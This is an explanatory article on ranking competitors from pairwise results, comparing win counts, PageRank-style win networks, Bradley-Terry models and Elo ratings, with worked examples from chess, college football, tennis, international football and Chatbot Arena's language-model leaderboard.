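# Ranking AI systems from pairwise contests: PageRank-style win networks and Bradley-Terry models under uneven opponent schedules

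## Why a win count misleads when opponents differ

Ranking from pairwise contests means ordering competitors using only a record of who beat whom. The problem arises in chess and football, in studies of which academic journals influence which, and since 2023 in the public evaluation of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Simply counting wins misleads when competitors face different opponents, and two main methods exist to address this. A win network passes credit from each loser to whoever beat it, much as Google's PageRank algorithm passes credit along the links between web pages. The Bradley-Terry model estimates a strength for each competitor so that the strengths together best explain the results.

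A competitor is anything being ranked, such as a team, a player or a language model. The schedule is the number of matches that each pair of competitors has played, and it is uneven when that number differs between pairs. The win matrix, C, is a table whose entry c_ij is the number of times competitor i beat competitor j. Each row adds up to a competitor's wins and each column to its losses; a draw can count as half a win for each side. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) point out in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that adding c_ij to c_ji gives the number of matches between i and j, so the win matrix contains the schedule as well as the results. A large c_ij may therefore mean that i is good at beating j, or only that the two met often.

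A rating is a number assigned to a competitor, and a ranking is the order you get by sorting the ratings. Two methods can produce quite different ratings but the same ranking, and for many purposes, such as deciding who gets into the playoffs or which model ranks first, only the order matters.

### A weaker competitor with a better record

Suppose each competitor has a true strength π, and i beats j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j), as in the Bradley-Terry model. Competitor X has strength 2 and meets only opponents of strength 4, so it wins 33% of its matches. Competitor Y has strength 1 and meets only opponents of strength 0.25, so it wins 80%. Sorting by win percentage puts Y far ahead, even though X would beat Y two times out of three.

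The raw number of wins also grows with the number of matches played. If X played 300 matches and Y played 100, X would have about 100 wins to Y's 80, and the count would give the right order by accident. Dividing wins by matches played corrects for this but doesn't account for who the opponents were.

The example has two more competitors, W with strength 4 and Z with strength 0.25. The table shows the expected win percentages under two schedules. In the first, every pair plays equally often. In the second, the only pairings are X against W, W against Z, and Z against Y, again equally often.

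| Competitor | True strength | Wins when all pairs meet | Wins when only X–W, W–Z and Z–Y meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| X | 2 | 63% | 33% |
| Y | 1 | 44% | 80% |
| Z | 0.25 | 12% | 13% |

Each system's strength is the same in both columns of percentages. Only the schedule changes, but that makes Y look as good as W, which is four times as strong.

The results still contain the information needed to correct this. X's odds of beating W are 1 to 2, W's odds of beating Z are 16 to 1, and Z's odds of beating Y are 1 to 4. Multiplying these gives the correct odds of 2 to 1 for X over Y, although the two never played. The calculation depends on the matches between W and Z, because without them no result would connect X's half of the table to Y's half, and no formula could compare the two halves. It also requires odds to multiply along a chain, as they always do under the Bradley-Terry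 rule but may not for real competitors.

### Round robins, and why they are rare

Win counts work in a round robin, a tournament in which everyone meets everyone equally often. The stronger of two competitors has the better chance of beating any third opponent, and a better than even chance of beating the other. Since all pairs play the same number of matches, the stronger competitor has more expected wins.

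The mathematician Ernst Zermelo recognized that counting wins worked well for the chess tournaments of the 1920s, which were round robins. But he wrote, in the English translation *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), that it "fails completely for broken-off tournaments", in which some players have played more games than others. The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, explains that the same work shows that win totals in a round robin rank the players in the same order as the strengths Zermelo's model estimates from those games, provided that no group of players won or lost every game against the rest.

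European football leagues are round robins too, with each team playing every other once at home and once away. They are fair only if the season is completed. *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, discusses a season that stopped early, when simple totals were no longer fair because teams had played different numbers of matches.

American college football comes nowhere near a full round robin. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the top division had 136 teams in the 2025–26 season, each playing 12 or 13 games. A full round robin would require 135 games per team, which would take more than two and a half years at one game a week. The matchups aren't random either, because teams belong to conferences, groups of a dozen or so colleges chosen roughly by geography. *A network-based ranking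 system for US college football* (Park and Newman, 2005) puts the share of games played inside conferences at about 75% in a typical season, while Feldman puts it at about 60% for 2025–26. A team in a weak conference can therefore win many games against weak opponents, as Y did.

*The Perron-Frobenius Theorem and the Ranking of Football Teams* (Keener, 1993) applied four ranking methods to the 106 college teams of the 1989 season. Fresno State won ten games and lost one, the fifth-best record in the country, but the methods ranked it 48th, 20th, 47th and 43rd, and neither national poll listed it. Washington won eight games and lost four, and the same methods ranked it 7th, 13th, 14th and 10th. Fresno State's true rank can't be known, and the four results vary widely, partly because each method also used game scores in its own way. But all four methods ranked Washington above Fresno State,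 the reverse of their order by wins.

Arenas are platforms that show a judge two language models' answers to the same prompt and rank the models from the votes. The best known, Chatbot Arena, opened in the spring of 2023. Its organisers wanted from the start a system that would work even if they couldn't collect enough votes on every pair (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Their schedule was uneven within a week because they first favoured pairings they expected to be strong, then switched to uniform random pairing, then added a model late.

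The imbalance grew with the platform. By December 2023 the platform had collected over 130,000 votes, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a progress report by LMSYS, which ran it. One model listed there had 1,041 votes and another had 15,974. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) later found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies' models appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while another company's never appeared in more than 3.3%. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the arena.

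Turnover is the main obstacle to matching every pair of models, because two models that were never on the platform at the same time cannot have met. The number of pairings is less of an obstacle than in football, since votes are easy to collect and models do not need rest. LMSYS ran into the turnover problem with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version, retired from the arena after June 2023, had a rating of 1201, and its June replacement had 1152. One possible explanation was that the March version had never faced the models that arrived after July. LMSYS brought it back to check, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well against the others. The schedule therefore probably did not explain the whole gap, but LMSYS needed new matches to find that out.

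### What it means to survive an uneven schedule

People who say that a ranking method copes with an uneven schedule can mean at least three different things.

A ranking method is schedule-invariant if, with luck averaged out over the long run, its ranking stays the same when the numbers of matches change but each pair's win probability does not. Win percentage lacks this property, as the table of four competitors shows. A method that takes account of opponents can still lack it. Hamilton and colleagues constructed a three-team tournament in which the weakest team plays six times as many matches against each rival, with every win rate unchanged. PageRank without its random jumps then moves that team from last place to first.

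A method that is schedule-invariant in the long run can still be badly wrong after a 12-game season, because luck matters when few matches have been played. If X has twice Y's strength, Y wins a single match between them one time in three and is still ahead after 11 matches about 12% of the time. This kind of error occurs under any choice of opponents, including a perfectly balanced round robin.

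A ranking can also be unstable, meaning that removing a few matches would change its order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that this can happen at the top of Bradley-Terry rankings of the kind Chatbot Arena publishes. If the top two models are close, their order can depend on very few votes, even when the arena has tens of thousands in total.

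A ranking method can be stable without being correct. If X and Y each play ten thousand matches against their usual opponents, their win percentages will be extremely accurate, and deleting a few results will hardly change them, but they will still put X and Y in the wrong order. An alphabetical ranking would also be perfectly stable, because it doesn't depend on the results. Feldman, who has advised college lacrosse coaches on rankings, likewise lists predictive success and robustness to small changes in the data separately among 25 possible qualities of a ranking system, and doubts that any system could score well on all of them.

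### A short history

In the 1890s, before either method existed, chess journals debated whether a player who did well against strong opponents should rank above one who scored more points against weak ones. Edmund Landau, later a leading number theorist, devoted his first publication to the question, as *Landau on Chess Tournaments* (2022) recounts, and proposed a way of computing scores that anticipated the win network. *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (Zermelo, 1929; sometimes dated 1928) introduced the strength model used for X and Y above and applied it to the New York chess tournament of 1924. Few people noticed it, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom the model is named, arrived at it independently in 1952. In the early 1960s American chess adopted Arpad Elo's rating system, which uses the same basic formula and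 updates ratings as new games come in.

H. E. Daniels appears to have been the first to connect win networks and the Bradley-Terry model. In 1969 he related the model to what is now recognisable as PageRank without random jumps. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (Selby, 2024) lists several later researchers who rediscovered versions of the link. Keener's 1993 football paper used a win-network method and a Bradley-Terry method side by side. PageRank itself dates from the 1990s, and *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) presented it as a way to rate web pages rather than competitors.

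LMSYS first ranked models on Chatbot Arena with Elo ratings, then moved to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. Elo suits chess players, whose form changes, so their recent games should count for more. LMSYS had the complete record of votes and was ranking models that mostly did not change, so the order of the votes should not have mattered. It reported steadier ratings and better confidence intervals after the switch, though the rankings stayed almost the same.

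## Win networks: giving more credit for beating strong opponents

A win percentage counts every win the same, which is why competitor Y could look as good as W by beating only the weak Z. In a win network, a win is worth more if the loser has a high rating. The loser's rating depends in turn on the ratings of the competitors it beat, so the ratings are calculated together by solving a set of equations, one for each competitor.

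Keener describes how to find the ratings by repeated calculation. Every team starts with a rating of 1. Each round then recalculates a team's rating by adding up the ratings of the teams it beat and dividing by the number of games it played. The first round gives the win percentage. In the second, each win counts for as much as the beaten team's win percentage. Keener had heard a prominent football coach suggest choosing the national champion that way. Further rounds take the opponents' opponents into account. The ratings normally settle into fixed proportions, so that another round multiplies them all by the same factor. Mathematicians call such a list of ratings an eigenvector and the factor its eigenvalue. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one set of proportions works, with every rating positive, provided that however you divide the teams into two groups, each group has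 at least one win over the other.

A single winless team violates that condition. Its rating falls to zero, so beating it adds nothing to the winner's score but still adds a game to the number that score is divided by. As Keener notes, a team would do better not to play a winless opponent than to beat it.

### How PageRank shares out a loser's score

The network has a point for each competitor and an arrow from each competitor to every other competitor that beat it. The simplest weight for the arrow from j to i is c_ij, the number of times i beat j. Some researchers draw the arrows from winner to loser instead, which makes no difference as long as they interpret the arrows accordingly.

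PageRank passes scores along these arrows. At each step, it divides every competitor's score among those who beat it, in proportion to its losses to each. If D lost three times to A and once to C, A gets three quarters of D's score and C gets one quarter. One win over a competitor is therefore worth that competitor's score divided by its total number of losses. The most valuable wins are over opponents who have high scores and seldom lose.

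*PageRank beyond the Web* (2014) explains the same process with an imaginary sports fan, who follows a team until it loses, then switches to the winner, and occasionally starts again with an arbitrary team. Hamilton and colleagues call this fan a "glory-seeker". A team's score is the share of time the fan spends supporting it. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* used a person surfing the web at random instead of a fan.

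The occasional fresh start is called the random jump. *Generalizing Google's PageRank to Rank National Football League Teams* (Govan, Meyer and Albright, 2008) shows why PageRank needs it, using ten games among six teams from the 2007 season. Washington, Dallas and Philadelphia lost only to one another, so a fan of any of them would never switch to the other three teams. Without jumps, those three would end up with the whole score and the others with zero. A jump probability of 15% leaves every team with some score.

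Houston, another of the six teams, won both its games. An undefeated team has no outgoing arrows, so the fan would have nowhere to go. The usual rule, which Govan and colleagues applied here, spreads an undefeated team's score equally over all the teams. Under this rule Houston came fourth, because the two teams it beat were the bottom two, while Washington came first with two wins and two losses. *PageRank beyond the Web* suggests that it may suit the story better if the fan stays with an undefeated team until the next jump, since nobody has beaten that team. On the same data this would raise Houston's score from 0.066 to 0.319 and move it from fourth place to first, ahead of Washington. Two games are too few to show which rule is right.

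### The formula, applied to tennis

Radicchi (2011), in *Who is the best player ever?*, applied PageRank to 133,261 men's professional tennis matches played between 1968 and October 2010. In the notation of the win matrix, the formula is:

P_i = (1 − q) · Σ_j (c_ij / L_j) · P_j + q / N + ((1 − q) / N) · Σ_u P_u

P_i is player i's score, N is the number of players, and the scores add up to 1. L_j is the number of times j lost, so c_ij / L_j is the share of j's losses that were to i. The probability of a random jump is q, which Radicchi set at 0.15, mainly by tradition. The first sum covers the players who lost at least once. The last term spreads the scores of the undefeated players, u, equally over everyone. Starting every player at 1/N and applying the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing gives the scores.

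When the formula is applied to a single knockout tournament, each extra match won multiplies a player's score by 2 − q, or 1.85. This is because everyone except the champion loses exactly once, and so passes credit to exactly one player, and a player who wins r matches has beaten opponents who had won 0, 1, 2 and so on up to r − 1 matches. The winner of a seven-round Grand Slam event gets about 74 times the score of a player who loses in the first round, while in a five-round event the ratio is about 22. The value of a tournament in Radicchi's method depends on who takes part and how many rounds there are, whereas the official rankings of the men's tour assign each tournament a value in advance.

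Over the whole period, Jimmy Connors ranked first, followed by Ivan Lendl and John McEnroe. Björn Borg, whose career was short, ranked 17th by wins but 10th by PageRank, and Rafael Nadal, still early in his career, ranked 40th by wins but 24th by PageRank. PageRank only partly offsets the advantage of a long career, because the score still rises strongly with the number of wins. *Complex Network Analysis of Men Single ATP Tennis Matches* (2018) updated the analysis with matches up to 2017 and still ranked Connors first, with Roger Federer about level with Lendl.

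Radicchi also ranked the players separately for each year and argued that the method could predict the next year's official number one. It did so for McEnroe in 1980, Pete Sampras in 1992 and Federer in 2003, among others. But it also ranked Goran Ivanišević first for 1996, Patrick Rafter for 1997 and Marcelo Ríos for 1998, and none of them was number one at the end of the following year. A few successes picked from four decades are weak evidence that the method can predict rankings.

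PageRank can partly correct the error with X and Y in the four-competitor example. Under the example's uneven schedule, PageRank without jumps correctly puts X well above Y, but it also drops Y below the weaker Z, which played twice as many matches.

### Two teams with five wins each

*PageRank Approach to Ranking National Football Teams* (Lazova and Basnarkov, 2015) illustrates the method with four imaginary teams that each play every other team three times. The scores in this table use a jump probability of 0.15.

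| Team | Wins | Wins | Losses | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 over B, 2 over C, 3 over D | 7 | 2 | 0.330 |
| C | 1 over A, 3 over B, 1 over D | 5 | 4 | 0.280 |
| D | 3 over B, 2 over C | 5 | 4 | 0.213 |
| B | 1 over A | 1 | 8 | 0.178 |

Lazova and Basnarkov report the same ranking with slightly different scores, which fit a jump probability of 0.10 rather than the 0.15 they state.

C and D both won five matches, but C ranks higher because it beat A. A lost only twice, so each loss passes on half of A's score, less the part that goes to random jumps. C's one win over A adds 0.140 to its score, half of C's total, while its three wins over B together add only 0.057. D also gets 0.057 from its wins over B, plus 0.119 from its two wins over C.

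Lazova and Basnarkov present this as an advantage of PageRank, since it accounts for the strength of the defeated opponent. But all four teams had the same schedule, so there were no harder opponents to correct for. C beat A once and D never did, but D won two of its three matches against C. C and D finished with the same number of wins, so the Bradley-Terry model would rate them equally, as its ratings follow win totals in a round robin. PageRank ranks C higher because a win over a stronger team adds more to a team's score, whether or not the schedule is uneven. For the same reason, B is close behind D despite having one win and eight losses, because its single win was also over A.

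### Counting indirect wins

Park and Newman started from an argument that fans often make: my team beat B, and B beat C, so my team is better than C even though they never played. They call this an indirect win over C. Their method for American college football adds up direct wins, indirect wins through one other team, indirect wins through two other teams, and so on, multiplying by a discount α for every extra step. It then does the same for losses and subtracts:

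w_i = Σ_j c_ij · (1 + α · w_j)

l_i = Σ_j c_ji · (1 + α · l_j)

score of i = w_i − l_i

In the equation for w_i, each win is worth 1 plus α times the beaten team's own win score. Beating a team that has won a lot therefore adds many indirect wins, and losing to a team that has lost a lot adds many indirect losses. If five teams beat the same strong opponent, each gets the full credit, whereas PageRank would split the opponent's score among them.

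In the four-team example, C has 15 indirect wins. Its one win over A adds A's seven wins, its three wins over B add one each, and its win over D adds five.

| Steps | C's wins | D's wins | C's losses | D's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | 44 | 48 |

At two steps, C has two more indirect wins than D but also two more indirect losses, so they're still tied. C moves ahead only at three steps. With α at 0.2, the complete scores are 3.6 for C and 2.6 for D. PageRank put B just behind D, but here B is far behind at −21.5 because its eight losses now count.

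The numbers in the table grow quickly with each step, so the discount α has to shrink them faster than they grow. In the long run, each step multiplies the number of indirect wins by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the win matrix, so the total is finite only if α is less than 1/λ. Park and Newman report that every season has had groups of teams that beat each other in a circle. Without such circles, λ would be zero and any discount would work. From 1998 to 2004, the limit on α was between 0.24 and 0.29.

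Within the limit, a small α keeps the ranking close to wins minus losses, and a large one gives more weight to indirect results. Park and Newman found that the higher-ranked team had won around 80% of the games already played for a wide range of α, with the best results at about 0.8 of the limit. Nobody can calculate λ until the season is over, so they estimated it from the schedule alone, treating every game as a coin toss. If every team plays k games, each team reached along a chain has k − 1 other games and wins half of them on average, so λ is (k − 1)/2. With 11 games each, λ is 5 and α is 1/5, or 0.2. Real results form fewer circles than coin tosses do, so the estimate of λ is too high by about a fifth or more in most seasons, which puts α near 0.8 of the true limit.

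The official ranking at the time, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS), combined computer methods with polls of human judges to choose the two teams for the championship game. For the BCS top 25 of 2004, Park and Newman's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the official one. The two rankings had the same top four teams, although Park and Newman's method swapped Oklahoma and Southern California at the top. It also put Georgia 16th rather than 7th. From 1998 to 2003, the two rankings shared at least three of their top five teams each year, but they also differed widely on some teams. In 2001, for example, Park and Newman's method put Tennessee first, and the BCS put it sixth.

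Park and Newman point out that agreeing with the official ranking doesn't prove a method is successful, since a better method would sometimes have to disagree with it. They also compared how well each ranking fitted the games among its own top teams. The BCS did better in four of the seven seasons, their method did better in one, and two were equal. Across all seven seasons, each ranking fitted 72% of these games. Their formula, with one adjustable number, therefore matched a mixture of algorithms and polls, although both rankings were based partly on the results of those games. In one test against outside information, Park and Newman ranked 26 male bison in Montana by their aggressive encounters, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the animals' breeding success.

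### Choices that change the ranking

The first choice is how to weight the arrows. If the weights are win counts, much of a loser's score goes to the opponents it met most often. Using win fractions (wins divided by matches between the pair) avoids this, but one win from one match then counts the same as ten wins from ten.

Score margins are useful when teams meet only once or twice, since a win by 30 points is stronger evidence that the winner is better than a win by one. Govan and colleagues used margins as weights, although counting each win as one gives the same ranking in their six-team example. *An application of Google's PageRank to NFL rankings* (Zack, Lamb and Ball, 2012) added more game statistics. The drawback of using margins is that teams can gain by running up the score against weak opponents.

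Keener's solution was to split one point between the two teams according to the score, using a curve that is steep around a draw and flat towards the extremes. A team that wins 21–20 gets 0.58 of the point and the loser gets 0.42. Winning 56–14 instead of 42–14 raises the winner's share only from 0.85 to 0.88. Even a heavily beaten team gets something, which also solves the problem of winless teams.

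Lazova and Basnarkov tried ten kinds of weight on 7,141 World Cup and qualifying matches. They compared the top 30 teams with the official all-time ranking of FIFA, world football's governing body, and measured the share of team pairs that were in the opposite order. This share ranged from 3.2% for a version of win fractions that favoured pairs who had met often to 5.0% for goals alone. Plain win fractions had 3.8% and win counts 4.0%. These differences are small, and they don't show which weights best measure strength, because the method that agrees best with an official ranking is the official method itself, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Limits of PageRank-based ranking methods in sports data*.

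The probability of jumping determines how far credit travels. At 0.15, the walker follows between five and six arrows on average before jumping, and at 0.5 it follows one. A lower probability gives distant results more weight, but it can make the ranking very sensitive to small changes in the network. Liao, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *Ranking in evolving complex networks*, cite research that recommends values around 0.5 for this reason. Lazova and Basnarkov got their closest match to FIFA's ranking at about 0.05. There is no generally accepted way to choose the probability.

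A large jump also gives every competitor a larger equal share, whatever its results. Shin, Park and Ahnert (2014), in *Ranking Competitors Using Degree-Neutralized Random Walks*, blame this for PageRank's poor predictions in their tests. They predicted each week's games from the earlier ones in two seasons each of American professional football and the English Premier League. PageRank came last of five methods in all four seasons, with 57% or 58% correct, while picking the team with the better win–loss difference got between 59% and 64%. But the jump may not have been the cause, because they ran PageRank with arrows from winner to loser, so that it measured only weakness, and they didn't try different jump sizes.

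Another choice is whether to score losses. Ordinary PageRank passes a competitor's score to those who beat it, but doesn't subtract anything for losing. Hamilton and colleagues show the consequence with a round robin of five teams. A beats B, C and D, and loses only to E. E's only win is against A, but it receives all of A's score, so without jumps E ties with A for first place. E has one win and three losses, yet it finishes above B, which has three wins and one loss. A jump of 0.15 breaks the tie but leaves E second. To correct for this, Hamilton and colleagues divide each team's score by its number of losses.

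Zhou and colleagues instead run PageRank a second time with the arrows reversed, so that bad scores pass from winners to losers, and subtract the result from the ordinary score. Ordinary PageRank always rates winless teams equally, but this method can rank one that lost to good teams above one that lost to weaker teams. In their simulations, it beat ordinary PageRank in every setting but did not always beat simple win percentage. Shin and colleagues also combine a random walk towards winners with one towards losers, and use the points scored to set the probability of each move. Their method correctly predicted 63% and 68% of the American games in the two seasons, beating win–loss difference by fewer than ten games a season. The two methods did about equally well in the Premier League, where every team plays every other team.

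The last choice is how much one win can be worth. Under Keener's eigenvector method, a strong team that plays mostly weak opponents can't earn a high rating, however well it does. Teams that lost more games than they won often made the top 25 by doing respectably against strong opponents. After coaches and fans complained, Keener devised a version in which a team can earn at most one point per game, either by doing well against a strong team or by crushing a weak one. Fresno State, which lost only once in 1989, rose from 48th to 20th, though the new version also used game scores differently. Keener chose its formula after much experimentation and judged it by whether the rankings angered fewer people.

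## The Bradley-Terry model: estimating strength from who beat whom

The Bradley-Terry model leaves the analyst fewer choices than a win network does. It uses a fixed rule to convert two competitors' strengths into a win probability. The ratings are the strengths that make the actual results most likely under that rule.

### Strength as odds

In the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor i has a strength π_i and beats competitor j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j), so the odds of i beating j are π_i to π_j. A competitor of strength 6 has 3 to 1 odds of beating one of strength 2, or a 75% chance. Doubling every strength leaves all the odds the same, so the scale is arbitrary. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2023) fixes the scale by setting the geometric mean of the strengths to 1. Each strength then equals the odds of beating a competitor of average strength.

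Statisticians often use the logarithm of strength, λ = log π, because the win probability then depends only on a difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_i − λ_j))

This is the logistic curve. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In this form the model is a case of logistic regression, so ordinary statistical software can fit it. The older Thurstone model uses a curve based on the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results. They also give a reason to prefer the logistic curve, one that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1955. If the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C, the Bradley-Terry model follows.

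### Actual wins equal expected wins

For any given set of strengths, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum over the win matrix:

log L = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij · log(π_i / (π_i + π_j))

An expected win lowers this sum slightly, and an upset lowers it a lot. The best-fitting strengths make the sum as high as possible.

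To find them, write m_ij for the number of matches between i and j, which is c_ij + c_ji. The terms that involve π_i are then (Σ_j c_ij) · log π_i − Σ_j m_ij · log(π_i + π_j). At the maximum, a tiny change in π_i makes no difference to the sum, so the derivative is zero:

(Σ_j c_ij) / π_i − Σ_j m_ij / (π_i + π_j) = 0

Multiplying by π_i and rearranging gives:

Σ_j c_ij = Σ_j m_ij · π_i / (π_i + π_j)

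The left side is the number of matches i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins given its strength and the opponents it met. The best-fitting strengths make the two sides equal for every competitor at once. Exactly one set of strengths does this, apart from the arbitrary scale, if the record meets the same condition as for Keener's method, that no group of competitors is unbeaten or winless against the rest. Otherwise some estimates go to zero or infinity.

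The left side counts wins regardless of opponent, so the model rates C and D equally in the four-team example, where C's losing record against D cancels out its win over A. A hard schedule helps a team's rating no matter which of its matches it won.

Hamilton and colleagues think the best argument for using the model in sport is that, among models that treat results as independent, it is the only one in which the schedule and each team's total wins contain everything the results reveal about strength. Leagues already rank teams by total wins in a round robin, and the model extends that principle to uneven schedules. They quote a mathematician who defends the equations by asking how anyone could claim, from the results alone, that a team should have won more games than it did. They reply that this overlooks luck. A team that won eight of 12 games may have deserved to win seven, but the equations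 treat all eight wins as deserved.

### Two competitors that never met

If P beats Q 20–10, Q beats R 20–10, and P never plays R, the best-fitting strengths are 4 for P, 2 for Q and 1 for R.

| Competitor | Strength | Actual wins | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 20 | 30 × 4/6 = 20 |
| Q | 2 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 30 × 2/6 + 30 × 2/3 = 30 |
| R | 1 | 10 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |

These results are about 30 times as probable with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 as they would be if all three competitors were equal.

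The model predicts that P would beat R in 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of their matches. This prediction comes entirely from multiplying odds of 2 to 1 by odds of 2 to 1, because P and R did not play each other in any of the 60 matches. If R had a style that troubled P, the record would not show it.

### Effective matches

David Firth, one of Hamilton's co-authors, has a way of explaining how the equations take account of the schedule. A natural rating for a competitor is its average probability of beating each of the others, which is the share of matches it would expect to win in a round robin. Another is its wins divided by matches played, with the number of matches adjusted for how hard they were. Firth calls the adjusted number effective matches:

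effective matches = expected wins against actual opponents / average probability of beating each other competitor

A competitor has fewer effective matches than real ones if its opponents were harder than average, and more if they were easier. Requiring the two ratings to agree gives the equations above, in which actual wins equal expected wins.

In the four-competitor example, suppose X plays 90 matches, all against the strong W, and Y plays 90, all against the weak Z. In the long run X wins 30 and Y wins 72. X would win 63% of its matches in a round robin, so its 90 matches count as 30 / 0.63, or about 48, effective matches. Y would win 44%, so its 90 matches count as 162. Wins per effective match are then 63% for X and 44% for Y, which correctly ranks X above Y.

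Firth applied an extended version of the model to English football in *How well are Premier League teams really doing?* (2016), three matches into the season. Hull had six points, while Chelsea and Manchester City had nine each, but Firth's table put Hull above both. Hull had lost only to Manchester United, the top team in the table, and had beaten two other fairly high-ranked teams. Chelsea and City had beaten lower-ranked opponents and had each played only one match away from home. Firth stressed that the table described how well teams had done so far and was not a forecast. After three matches, luck could easily account for Hull's position.

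### Computing the strengths

The equations have no general solution that you can write down directly, because each strength depends on the others. Zermelo's method starts from any positive guesses and repeatedly replaces each strength using this formula:

new π_i = Σ_j c_ij / Σ_j (m_ij / (π_i + π_j))

It always reaches the best-fitting strengths if they exist, but it can be slow. Newman rearranged the same equations into a different formula:

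new π_i = Σ_j (c_ij · π_j / (π_i + π_j)) / Σ_j (c_ji / (π_i + π_j))

The numerator adds up i's wins, with more credit for stronger opponents, and the denominator adds up its losses. This looks much like a win network.

If the strengths of P, Q and R all start at 1 and are updated one at a time, Newman's formula gives 2, 1.43 and 0.71 after one pass and 2.86, 1.43 and 0.71 after two, which is a ratio of exactly 4 to 2 to 1. With Zermelo's formula, the ratio of P's strength to R's is only 2.7 after two passes and 3.8 after five.

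Newman found larger differences on larger problems. With 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 matches, Zermelo's method needed about 1,270 passes on average and Newman's needed 12. On a set of almost 250,000 judgments about which of two people in photographs looked older, Newman's method cut the running time from over eight minutes to 11 seconds. The two methods give the same answers and differ only in computing time.

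Newman's formula requires updating the strengths one at a time. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) showed in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the strengths may never settle if you update them all at once. For example, if P, Q and R start with strengths of 4, 1 and 1, updating them together gives 2, 2 and 0.5, then 4, 1 and 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

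### Draws and home advantage

Instead of counting a draw as half a win for each side, a model can give draws their own probability. In a version that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a draw are in the proportions

π_i : π_j : 2ν√(π_i π_j)

where ν sets how common draws are and comes from the data along with the strengths. If ν is 0.5, two equal competitors draw a third of their matches. If one is four times as strong as the other, they draw 29%, and the stronger wins 57%. The best-fitting strengths in Davidson's model make each competitor's actual points equal its expected points, with half a point for a draw. In a round robin it therefore ranks competitors in the same order as the half-win rule does.

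Draws are common when people compare language models, since two answers are often about equally good. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that Davidson's model and a similar one, which both use a single number for how common ties are, had errors of more than 10% when fitted to the ties on Chatbot Arena. Letting that number vary between pairs of language models cut the errors about a hundredfold. Extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat, and a statistical model can fit ties badly and still rank the language models correctly, so this result alone doesn't show that the half-win rule gives a wrong order.

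To account for home advantage, the model adds one parameter, η, which multiplies the home side's strength. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the probability of a home win as ηπ_i / (ηπ_i + π_j). With η at 1.5, a team wins 60% of its home matches against an equal opponent. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats home advantage as one of many match circumstances that the model can include this way. Another is an item's position in a list of search results.

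### How uncertain the strengths are

The data determine only differences between log-strengths, so uncertainty intervals should be calculated for those differences. When two competitors have played n matches and one wins with probability p, the variance of the estimated difference is about 1 / (n · p · (1 − p)). For P and Q this is 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of 48% to 81% for P's chance of beating Q. The estimate for P against R combines the estimates for P against Q and Q against R, so their variances add up to 0.30. The predicted 80% chance that P beats R then has a 95% interval of 58% to 92%.

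In a more connected schedule, the errors in the estimated strengths are related, so comparing two competitors by their separate intervals can mislead. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs. The Thurstone model gave St. Gallen a score of 0.325 and Milan 0.240, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. If the errors were independent, the difference of 0.085 would have a standard error of 0.062 and could easily be chance. But the errors tend to go in the same direction, because both scores are measured relative to Stockholm's. The correct standard error is about 0.043, or about half the difference.

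Another approach is the bootstrap, which draws matches at random from the record, with repeats allowed, and estimates the ratings again from each new sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes doing this 1,000 times and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ratings. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which describes an arena for image and video generation models, instead used each model's lowest and highest ratings. That range tends to widen as you draw more samples, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence.

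### Elo: the same curve, one match at a time

Elo ratings put log-strengths on a different scale. *SciArena* (2025), which describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, gives the standard formulas. If i has rating R_i and j has R_j, i's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 are about 120 points apart. After each match, i's rating changes to

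new R_i = R_i + K · (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. K determines how far one result can move a rating.

The difference S − E is also the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for that one match with respect to i's log-strength, so each Elo update is a small step towards ratings that make the latest result more likely. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) calls this stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, and proves that if the Bradley-Terry model is true, Elo estimates the strengths about as fast as the best known methods. Elo needs to store only the current ratings, not past matches.

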